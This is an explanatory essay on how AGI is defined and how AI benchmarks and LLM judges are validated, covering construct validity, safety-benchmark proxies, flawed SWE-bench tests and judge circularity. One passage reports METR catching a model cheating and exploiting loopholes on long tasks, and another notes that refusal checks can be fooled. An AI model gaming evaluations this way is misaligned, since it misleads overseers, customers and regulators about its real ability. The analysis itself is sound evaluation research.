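*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult across all the abilities in a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, such as memory, reasoning and speed. They found that models had a "jagged" profile, strong on knowledge but very weak at storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 scored a little under 60%, well short of AGI, although it passed the Turing test, where interrogators took it for the human in 59% of the longer games.

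The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thinks performance is the wrong measure because a developer can get almost any performance by supplying enough practice. On this view, a beginner who plays decent chess after a weekend shows more intelligence than a program that needed millions of games to reach the same standard. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks therefore use unfamiliar puzzles. For example, early versions show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

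Other definitions are based on economic output. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A contract could go further and define AGI as a certain amount of profit, which would be exact and easy to audit. But a company could then bring AGI closer by raising its prices, or lose it in a recession without any change to its models. Such a definition might be sensible in an agreement about when one company has to pay another, but it keeps almost nothing of what "intelligence" meant before.

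Aguilera Briones took one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and asked what each kind of definition implies about it. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025:

| What the definition counts | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|
| Performance on many tasks | Yes |
| Position on a scale of capabilities | No |
| Profile of human mental abilities | No |
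| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Can't tell without evidence about jobs |

He also considers people who won't answer yes or no because they think "AGI" is too unclear. The verdicts depend on his own scoring, which nobody else has repeated, and newer models might change some of them. But his main point doesn't depend on these details, because the evidence for the claim is only about performance, which can't show that a system meets a definition based on something else.

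Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current models already have general intelligence. They point out that we call people intelligent without requiring them to be perfect or good at everything, and they see no reason to require more of a machine. This is a fair complaint about some definitions. A woman with amnesia who can't form new long-term memories would lose points on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, but her friends would rightly still call her intelligent. They would also know not to give her a job that takes several months to learn. People who hear that AGI has arrived are likely to expect it to do such jobs, and Chen and colleagues' argument is not evidence that current models can.

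So the two sides may agree about what the models can do but disagree about what to call them. Aguilera Briones thinks that more evidence about capabilities won't end the dispute, because calling something intelligent expresses approval as well as describing it, and people value different abilities. He wants public bodies to ask who wrote each definition, who profits from it and who may revise it. A company can benefit from a sound definition, but a regulator still has a good reason not to let that company decide alone whether its product meets it.

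Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, is more hopeful about finding a single definition. He treats the problem as one of explication and compares six candidates, including Boring's idea that intelligence is what the tests test. He wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing whether we are comparing two people, two machines, or a person and a machine. He proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. This would make comparisons easier if the ability could be measured fairly in both people and machines. A critic could still ask why someone who predicts well but gains nothing from it should count as less intelligent.

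### One model, two scores

Even a carefully designed test makes a poor definition. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts a system into unfamiliar environments that it has to figure out for itself. People can solve all of them, while the best leading model at the time scored about 0.5%. A hypothetical later model could score 60% with one *harness* and 95% with another.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In this imaginary case, the first harness works the same way for every company's models. The second lets the model use its developer's features for managing context, the text the model can draw on while it works.

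If we defined general intelligence as scoring at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3, the model would qualify with one harness but not the other. We could reasonably apply the definition to the model and harness together, just as we might test a person with a notebook, but we would then need to decide which harnesses are fair. Chollet's definition should help, because it depends on how much a system learned for itself and how much its designers supplied. Neither percentage measures this, so the score can't be all he means by intelligence.

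Even a perfect score with both harnesses wouldn't settle whether the model is AGI. A test can stop being useful for comparing models before anyone has shown that they have the property it was meant to detect.

### Moving the goalposts

Some people see this as evasive. For decades, critics said that machines couldn't hold a human conversation, and when machines did, they said that conversation had never shown intelligence. If critics drop every test once a machine passes it, no result could ever be evidence that a machine is intelligent. Their belief that machines aren't intelligent would then be like Roxanne's belief that her fuel gauge is reliable, which nothing in her notes could have contradicted.

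The opposite view is that the critics are correcting a proxy, as thermometer makers did when they stopped trusting mercury at high temperatures. Researchers chose conversation as a test because, in people, it goes with abilities such as learning and planning. If a machine can hold a conversation without those abilities, the test is worse than we thought, and fairness to the machine is not a good reason to keep using it.

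Some objections to the Turing test identify real flaws, while others are invented to avoid an unwelcome result. The timing of an objection helps distinguish the two. Block and French criticised the test decades before the models Jones and Bergen tested passed it, so they can't have invented their objections to avoid that result. A critic who called the test decisive until 2024 and worthless in 2026 would need to explain the change.

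Suppose the critic thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine is intelligent, and that an intelligent machine would pass the test 90% of the time and an unintelligent one only 5% of the time. If the machine passes, her estimate that it is intelligent should rise to 67%. She might then study the transcripts, notice that interrogators relied mostly on slang and typing style, and decide that half of all unintelligent language models would pass. Her estimate should then be about 17%. This revision is legitimate if the transcripts support it. But if she keeps the 5%, she has to raise her original 10%, and if she changes the 5% only because she dislikes the answer, the charge of evasion is fair.

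A critic should also say what would satisfy her. After an OpenAI model did well on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. On this criterion, replacing a passed test with a new one is part of the method, and critics might run out of tasks and have to concede. A determined critic could keep searching for odd puzzles that happen to suit human eyes, and French would point out that human abilities still set the standard. But the criterion improves on the habit of dropping each test after a pass, because the search for new tasks could fail.

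Those who see evasion also argue that critics apply a double standard, because we accept a student's answers in an oral examination as evidence that she understands but don't accept the same answers from a machine. However, good answers, like following commands in tests for consciousness, can be stronger evidence in people than in machines. A student who doesn't understand chemistry has rarely read enough of it to answer an hour of unexpected questions, whereas a language model may have processed more chemistry than any student could read in a lifetime. The examiner can partly correct for this by asking the machine about problems nobody has written about. If it keeps answering such questions well, the examiner has much less reason to treat it differently from the student.

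## What a benchmark score can show

Even if an examiner gives an AI model chemistry problems that nobody has written about, she has to decide what its score means. A good score might come from understanding, memory of similar problems, or skill at writing what examiners like. She can't check the score against the model's true level of understanding, because nobody knows that level. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary for judging benchmarks.

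### Tests with nothing to check them against

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should find out about a test before publishing it. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained its main new idea, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They contrast it with cases that are easier to check. An employer who asks applicants to arrange blocks to predict who will do the job well can find out later whether the high scorers did. A teacher who picks fifty words at random from the year's spelling list can defend her test by pointing to the list.

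A test of anxiety can't be checked against a job record or a word list. Cronbach and Meehl call anxiety a *construct*, an attribute that we suppose people have and expect their test results to reflect. They say construct validity becomes an issue whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of something that nobody has "operationally defined". If anxiety were defined as the score on the test, there would be nothing to validate.

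In "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no tendency to rise and fall together, and 1 means that they do so perfectly.) If we only want to predict sweating, the correlation is all we need. Once somebody says that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations of the correlation become relevant. X might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would presumably sweat at the news too. In that case, X's correlation with sweating should be different when the bad news is about money.

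Suppose researchers then find that X correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. This is *convergent* evidence, because X agrees with other measures of the same or similar things. The researchers also find that X is almost unrelated to social class and career aims, which a measure of ambition should track. This is *discriminant* evidence, because X doesn't correlate with things it isn't supposed to measure.

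These results support the claim about anxiety only because we have a theory, however rough, of how anxious people behave. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a *nomological network*, a set of laws that connect constructs to each other and to things we can observe. They think the network also gives the word "anxiety" its meaning, so we will know exactly what anxiety is only when we know all the laws about it.

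Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could usually express construct validity, but they showed how to put limits on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other. Suppose a creativity test has a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the variation in scores is irrelevant, leaving aside random error. If the test also has a correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that takes some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 0.60², or 36%. That puts creativity's share between 36% and 84%, though the lower limit could be too high, because the test and the puzzle might both reward something else, such as patience.

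AI researchers can look for the same kinds of evidence. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluation should learn from social science. They mention that some scores for mathematical reasoning are correlated with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data. Someone who can multiply should do about as well with a rare number as with a common one, so the correlation is discriminant evidence against the claim that the scores measure only reasoning.

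Cronbach and Meehl report a colleague's suggestion that a test may still be a good measure of intellectual ability if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, but is a poor one if coaching raises only the scores. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on practice questions could check whether the model also gets better at the work the benchmark represents.

### Validating a test and its theory together

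This procedure looks circular because researchers use a theory of anxiety to show that a test measures anxiety, then use the test's results to support the theory. Cronbach and Meehl accept that neither the test nor the theory is established before the other. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed, and researchers can't tell which from the failure alone.

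They reply that the prediction can fail. Roxanne's notes about her fuel gauge could never conflict, but the design of test X did not guarantee that friends would see high scorers as tense. When such a prediction comes true, it supports the theory and the test together, even if we can't say how much it supports each.

A researcher could still protect her test by changing the theory after every failure. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require new data to test a changed theory. They also put the burden of proof on the test when someone wants to use it in practice. A psychologist may privately suspect that the theory is at fault, but he shouldn't make final decisions about patients based on that suspicion.

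They also want varied predictions. Suppose a test that actually measures ambition has a 30% chance of passing each of five checks for whether it measures anxiety. If the checks are independent, it has about a 0.2% chance of passing all five. If they are five slightly different experiments on sweaty palms, the chance could stay close to 30%.

A test can eventually become more trustworthy than the judgements researchers first used to check it, as thermometers became more trustworthy than touch. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl would accept an IQ of 135 even if three teachers called the child stupid, and would look for another explanation for the complaints, such as poor study habits. Whether that is reasonable depends on how many other predictions based on the test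 have proved correct since researchers stopped relying on teachers.

Many tests don't have such a record. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use these networks to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends separating the evaluation of a theory from the validation of a test. This would make it clearer which of the two a researcher is defending, though she would still need some theory to work out what her test should agree with.

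### Must the property exist?

According to *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and higher temperatures make the mercury rise.

The two accounts of validity differ when good evidence supports a false theory. Chemists once believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. *The End of Construct Validity* points out that if validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, measures of phlogiston were valid until chemists refuted the theory. On Borsboom's account they were never valid, because phlogiston does not exist.

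Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, adds that psychologists' networks are too loose to pick out one property. Suppose all we know about intelligence is that it correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour. Other properties, perhaps including years of schooling, fit that description too, so a test could fit the network perfectly and measure one of them instead of intelligence.

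Borsboom also separates validity, which a test either has or lacks, from validation, which is the work of finding out whether a test is valid. Correlations are evidence used in validation. Defining validity as having the right correlations is a mistake, much like defining helpfulness as having good ratings. Validity also differs from usefulness because, as Borsboom points out, a test can be useful for purposes that have nothing to do with measurement.

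This account states more clearly what a test has to do, but it doesn't give researchers a new way to find out whether a test does it. Someone who wants to know whether reasoning ability causes a model's score will run much the same checks that Cronbach and Meehl described. A valid test in Borsboom's sense can still be a bad one. If a reasoning benchmark depends slightly on reasoning and heavily on following instructions about format, differences in reasoning still cause differences in scores. Borsboom leaves the question of how well a test measures something to other parts of psychology, but someone choosing between two models needs an answer.

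The causal account also fits some properties better than others. The amount of insulting language in a book consists of the insults rather than causing them. "Safety" may be partly like this. A model that refuses dangerous requests, keeps secrets and leaves other people's files alone may have one underlying trait that produces all three habits, or it may have three separate habits that we group under one word. If the habits are separate, we can't derive their weights from a hidden quantity, so someone has to choose the weights and defend the choice as an explication.

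### Where a proxy turns into a definition

Wallach and colleagues describe measurement as having four levels, adapted from a framework that political scientists use. Their main example is measuring how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups.

| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by a term | Text that demeans any group, in any sense |
| Systematised concept | An explicit definition that says what to observe | How often a text likens women, people over 40 or people with disabilities to animals, objects or diseases |
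| Instrument | The procedure for observing it | Trained annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up their counts |
| Measurements | The results | A number for each of the chatbot's outputs |

Separating the second level from the third helps people identify what went wrong. Suppose a chatbot uses a slur but gets a count of zero. If the definition leaves out slurs, it is too narrow, and more careful annotators won't help. If the definition includes slurs but the annotators didn't recognise this one, the definition is fine and the annotators need better training. The separation also lets people who know nothing about software criticise the definition. For example, people with disabilities might point out that calling them "inspirational" can be demeaning, which a list of animal comparisons would miss.

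According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often seem to go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models repeat stereotypes. Both came with broad definitions of a stereotype and relied on crowdworkers, who had to decide hard cases for themselves. Workers might disagree, for instance, about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

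When nobody has written a systematised concept, the proxy becomes the definition, because only the workers' choices determine exactly what the score counts. The researchers report a number, and readers who see the word "stereotype" next to it assume the ordinary meaning. Those readers have gone from the score (the fourth level) back to the broad concept (the first) without a definition that anyone could check.

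A definition isn't enough if it just repeats the instrument, as it did for the company that called a model safe if it refused 99% of the requests in its test suite. A good check is whether a different instrument could measure the same thing. Annotators and a computer program can both count comparisons to animals, and if their counts differ, at least one is wrong. Only the company's suite can measure how often a model refuses the requests in that suite, so no other instrument could show that the suite is wrong.

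Researchers sometimes reply that they already check their instruments against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues think this covers only a narrow part of validity, and warn that commonly used labels may never have been validated. If crowdworkers labelled stereotypes without a clear definition, a program that reproduces their labels perfectly also reproduces their confusion about what a stereotype is.

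### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues studied how often people who publish benchmarks define and validate what they measure. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened them for relevance, leaving 522. Finally, 29 experts read those papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a standard list of questions about each.

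Of the papers, 78.2% defined their phenomenon, but 47.8% of those used a contested definition, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault. Any definition of "harmlessness" will be contested, and writing one down lets readers see what they disagree with.

Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though Bean and colleagues accepted as evidence an author's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better. About 35% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which can provide convergent evidence. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the other papers would find it hard to tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance.

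The tasks were often very different from the work they represented. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 21.1% required answers in a special format, so a model could lose marks for formatting even when its reasoning was sound. Reusing human exams can cause a less obvious problem, which Bean and colleagues illustrate with AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

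These percentages are uncertain because they depend on reviewers' judgements, and the reviewers didn't always agree. When two of them read the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. A paper that reports no evidence of validity may still describe a valid benchmark, but it gives readers no particular reason to think so.

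### Proxies of proxies

Safety benchmarks have a further problem because developers care about harm, which usually happens long after the test and somewhere else. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% tested only for known risks that the benchmark's creators had specified in advance, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass and fail rates. Only 36 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for their severity scale.

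Yu and colleagues warn that safety scores often depend on a chain of proxies. A benchmark might send a model dangerous requests, and a program might search the replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that". The phrase is a proxy for refusing, refusing these requests is a proxy for refusing dangerous requests in general, and that is a proxy for preventing harm. A model could say the phrase and still give the instructions. It could refuse in English and comply in Welsh. Or it could refuse to reveal something anyone can find in a library, which prevents very little harm.

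The errors add up even if every proxy is fairly good. Suppose each of the three links in this chain has a correlation of 0.8, and the errors at one link are unrelated to those at the others. The correlation between the score and harm is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The square of that is about 0.26, so the score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in harm. Checking one link, such as whether the program recognises refusals, doesn't establish how strong the whole chain is.

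Yu and colleagues suggest improving one link by accounting for how often people make each kind of request. For each category, they multiply the share of benchmark requests that a model answers (1 minus its refusal rate) by the share of real requests in that category. They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and request rates from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their printed results for violence and sexual content don't follow from this formula, so the last column below gives recalculated values for all four results.

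| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Answered requests per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The model's refusal rate is lowest for violence, but people ask for sexual content so much more often that the model would answer about six times as many of those requests. A developer who wanted to reduce the total number of answered requests would start with violence if she looked only at refusal rates, and with sexual content if she looked at the number of requests answered.

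The last column is still a proxy. It is accurate only if the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's, and real users may phrase theirs less bluntly. It also counts every answer equally, although one answer that helps a desperate person hurt himself could matter more than 900 explicit stories. A developer who treated the column as the definition of risk would address self-harm last.

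### When evaluators reject their own scores

Evaluators sometimes decide that a score is wrong even though they followed the scoring procedure correctly. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether models can fix faults in software from 12 open-source projects. The model reads a description of a fault and writes a fix, which has to pass two sets of hidden tests. OpenAI explains that one set fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is gone, while the other checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

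In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove bad problems by having three experienced engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and it kept 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in 2026, describes an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests, the description or both in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many fixes that worked. For example, a test might require a function name that the description never mentioned.

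If solving a problem meant passing its hidden tests, no test could reject a correct solution. The engineers must have meant something else by a solution, presumably code that does what the description asks for. They can be wrong about that too, but they judged the code and the description directly, so their verdicts didn't depend on the tests they were examining.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble solving. That percentage amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. The audit left out the problems that o3 seemed to solve, where most tests that accept bad fixes would be. It was therefore better suited to finding where the benchmark underrates models than where it overrates them.

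Scores may also overrate models. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce the original human fix for some problems, which suggests that they had seen it in training. If the 82 faulty problems were impossible to solve from their descriptions, even a perfect programmer couldn't score above about 84%, but a model that remembered the original fixes could. A score above that might be better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

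OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the company later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well.

In June 2026, cheating also made a score's meaning unclear. METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this isn't how long the model can keep running. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software.

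Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Under that rule, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that excluding them gave 71 hours, but removed so much evidence about long tasks that the plausible range ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

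OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, so METR may have left something out. But the approval requirement hardly explains the finding that OpenAI's model cheats unusually often.

A better scoring program might catch more of the cheating, but it couldn't settle how to count the attempts it caught. Someone has to decide what completing a task means, which in Wallach and colleagues' terms is a question about the systematised concept. If it means satisfying the scoring program, the figure above 270 hours is the natural one to use. METR's usual rule is based on a different definition, in which the model has to do the work within the rules. That definition suits a customer who wants a working program, because a trick that only satisfies the scoring program is useless to them.

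The same rule may mislead someone who wants to know how capable the model is. When a model cheats on a 20-hour task, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. If Sol could have finished some of the tasks it cheated on, 11.3 hours underestimates its ability, and a regulator who used that figure to decide on precautions might ask for too few.

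## AI models as judges of AI models

Once developers have decided what counts as a good answer, they need a way to apply that standard to thousands of answers. A program can check whether code passes a test, but not whether advice is sound or an essay is clear. Developers used to pay people to grade such answers. Many now use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades the outputs of AI systems, because it is faster and cheaper. For example, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models to judge whether web pages are relevant to Bing searches.

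The developer gives the judge a prompt containing the question, the system's answer, grading instructions and sometimes a reference answer. The judge outputs a grade or, if the prompt contains two answers, marks one as better. A program repeats this for every question and averages the results.

An LLM judge's grades can be good evidence, just as a human rater's can. But the judge may have been trained on much of the same text as the chatbot it is grading, or even be the same model, so it may make the same mistakes, which a human rater rarely does.

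### How the circle gets in

The simplest failure occurs when a judge grades its own model family. Dietz and colleagues cite several studies of *self-preference*, in which judges favour text from their own family, and say this can happen even when people see no real difference in quality. They attribute this to language models assigning high probability to text like their own and tending to rate probable text as good. Valence, which makes AI coaching software, found that self-preference inflated its estimates of how well the coaching worked. It now uses different models to write the coaching and to score it.

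An evaluation can also become circular when the judge's preferences influence the graded system's training. A developer might train a chatbot on answers written by the judge model, or keep only the training examples that the judge rated highly. Researchers call this *preference leakage*. It can happen by accident, because a team that downloads training data may not know which model wrote or filtered it.

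Finally, the model that acts as judge may also write the reference answers. Replacing the judge with a person wouldn't fully solve this problem, because a person who grades answers by comparing them with the reference will mark a correct answer as wrong whenever the reference is wrong.

### A judge that prefers its copy

Suppose a judge model supplies the answer key for a test of two-option questions, and it picks the right option 80% of the time. If a copy of the judge takes the test, it gives the same answers as the judge and scores 100%, although only 80% of its answers are right.

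Another system is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the judge's. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, of the questions. Both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, where they give the same wrong answer because there are only two options. The better system therefore scores 77%.

| System | How often it is right | Score from the judge | Score from an unrelated judge that is also right 80% of the time |
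|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the judge | 80% | 100% | 68% |
| Better system | 95% | 77% | 77% |

If the judge's answers defined correctness, the copy would score 100%, and the better system would be marked wrong on 23% of the questions. On most of these (19% of all questions), the better system is right and the judge is wrong. Even a system that was always right would score only 80%.

The unrelated judge makes as many errors but ranks the systems correctly. If a judge is right with probability *q* and a system with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the system's score is *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*). For a judge that is right 80% of the time, this is 0.2 + 0.6*a*, which rises with *a*. We could calculate from a score of 77% that the system is right 95% of the time. So an inaccurate judge can still be useful if its errors are unrelated to those of the systems it grades and we know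 how often it makes them.

### Rankings under a leaked signal

Dietz and colleagues tested what happens when a judge's grades leak into the systems it is grading. They used results from the 2024 round of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Each system ranks documents for each query and receives a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when relevant documents are near the top. Both human assessors and an LLM judge called UMBRELA had graded the documents for relevance.

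The researchers ranked the 60 best systems by human grades and by UMBRELA's grades, and compared the two rankings. They then simulated a leak by reordering every system's list according to UMBRELA's grades, and compared the two rankings again. They measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs.

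| Systems compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs on which people and judge disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60 original systems | 0.84 | 8% |
| The same 60 after the leak | 0.63 | 18% |
| The top 20 after the leak | 0.44 | about 28% |

After the leak, twelve systems had nearly perfect scores, above 0.95, with UMBRELA's grades, but scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades.

The low figure for the top 20 is weaker evidence against the leak than it looks. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier analysis, with no simulated leak, in which the judge's and human assessors' rankings of the top 20 systems had a tau of only 0.51. Good systems are similar in quality, so even a judge with no connection to them will often put them in the wrong order. The simulation was also an extreme case, because it gave every system the judge's exact grades. A system that had only learned from similar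 data would probably gain less.

Human assessors judged that the reordering improved the search results, so a developer has good reason to build UMBRELA into a search system. But she then needs a different way to measure how well the system works.

Li and colleagues studied what happens when a model writes the reference answers. They used 2025 tests in which 59 systems wrote long reports on 16 topics from news articles. People had written questions that a good report should answer, and a system's score was the share its reports answered. Li and colleagues had language models write the questions and answers from the source articles instead, and checked whether the systems ranked in the same order.

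Tau was 0.734 when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions and 0.319 when Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote them. Ten of the systems had used Llama to plan their reports around similar questions, and these systems scored unusually high on Llama's questions. The researchers think this circularity explains much of the difference, and they expect Claude's questions would favour systems that used Claude in the same way.

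But the experiment changed two things at once. Claude may write better questions than Llama, and the researchers found Claude's more closely tailored to what the reader had asked for. Both figures also come from comparisons in which a program decided whether the reports answered the questions. When people made those decisions for the human-written questions, the resulting ranking had a tau of 0.505 with both the ranking from Claude's questions and the ranking from Llama's. Claude's advantage remained only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top systems, and it was smaller there.

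### Steady verdicts that miss the point

Researchers often test a judge by changing something irrelevant, such as the formatting of an answer, and checking that the verdict stays the same. A judge that gave every answer the same grade would pass this test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests whether the verdict changes when it should.

One study asked seven judges whether scientific claims from four domains went further than the evidence supported. Suppose a small trial supports the claim "This drug may reduce migraine pain in adults". Reordering the sentence shouldn't affect the verdict. The verdict should change if "adults" becomes "all patients", which makes the claim cover more people, or if "may" is deleted, which makes it more certain.

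A language model wrote the edits, but three people independently decided whether each one pushed the claim beyond the evidence. Otherwise the researchers would have been testing models against another model's judgments. On average, any two of the three people agreed 85% of the time. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict and 96 of the 190 meant to leave it unchanged.

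Each judge gave a numerical grade, and the researchers turned its grades into verdicts using a cutoff chosen so that the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. This second rate ranged from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The judges changed their verdicts on 38.3% of the edits that made a claim cover more cases, but on only 26.2% of those that made it more certain. The rate was lowest, at 21%, for edits that removed a word such as "may".

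All seven judges appear to be smaller, cheaper models, so the best current models may do better. The paper also warrants some caution because its abstract reports a result about prompting models to be accurate that, according to a later section, the researchers did not measure. But the main experiment shows why consistency isn't enough, since two judges that both overlook the deletion of "may" will agree.

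A judge can also rank whole systems well without being reliable on single answers, because errors on single answers can cancel out when averaged over many. Dietz and colleagues cite a study in which an automatic measure ranked dialogue systems in the same order as people did, although its correlation with people's ratings of individual replies could be as low as 0.12. Such a measure is good enough for choosing a chatbot, but not for deciding whether a particular piece of medical advice is safe to send.

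### Can a better model break the circle?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that improving the models cannot remove this kind of circularity. Their main example is an *agent*, a model that takes actions by calling software tools. Suppose an agent must assess whether a task is risky, and calls a tool named "risk expert". The tool is another language model, which returns "high risk". Because this guess came from a tool, the agent's software records it next to the results of database searches, as if someone had observed the risk.

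Their argument, which they present as a theorem, assumes three things about the software:

1. It treats statements from the agent and from its tools as the same kind of thing.
2. It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation.
3. It lets statements written by language models affect which claims it accepts.

Under these assumptions, one model's claim can gain support from another's without any observation of the world. A stronger "expert" model might write a more convincing assessment, but still without observing anything. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that LLM judges have the same flaw whenever the software doesn't distinguish a model's opinion from an observation.

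They offer no experiments, and their conclusion depends heavily on the second assumption. They acknowledge that developers can prevent the problem by labelling each tool as one that observes, calculates or generates text, and by never counting generated text as an observation. So they haven't shown that circularity is unavoidable for language models in general.

Their argument is also consistent with treating a judge's opinion as evidence. We rely on a doctor's opinion if she has a good record, even though it isn't an observation of a disease either. Suppose a judge approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it should raise the estimated probability that an answer is right from 50% to 80%. For a better judge that approves 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the ratio is 19 and the estimate should rise from 50% to 95%. In this case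 a better model helps a great deal, provided someone has established those percentages without relying on the judge.

A judge that grades its copy's answers by comparing them with its own will approve all of them. Approval is equally likely whether an answer is right or wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it isn't evidence that the answer is right. If we replace both models with ones that are right 95% of the time, the answers will be better, but the ratio will still be 1. Romanchuk and Bondar are correct that improving the model doesn't help in this case, and we need a source of information whose errors don't match the model's.

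Dietz and colleagues suggest using several judges and taking the majority verdict, leaving out any judge related to the system being graded. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, it is right only 80% of the time. Models from different companies learn from overlapping text, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. We can't tell where from the judges' agreement, because they may be agreeing on a distorted signal (Caban 2026, *Measurement Without Validity*).

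Li and colleagues required every reference answer to come from a particular news article, so a reader can check it against the article. This makes it harder for a model to invent facts. But the model still selects which facts a good report should mention, and a system built on the same model may make similar choices. Llama's questions also came from the articles, and they still favoured the systems that had used Llama.

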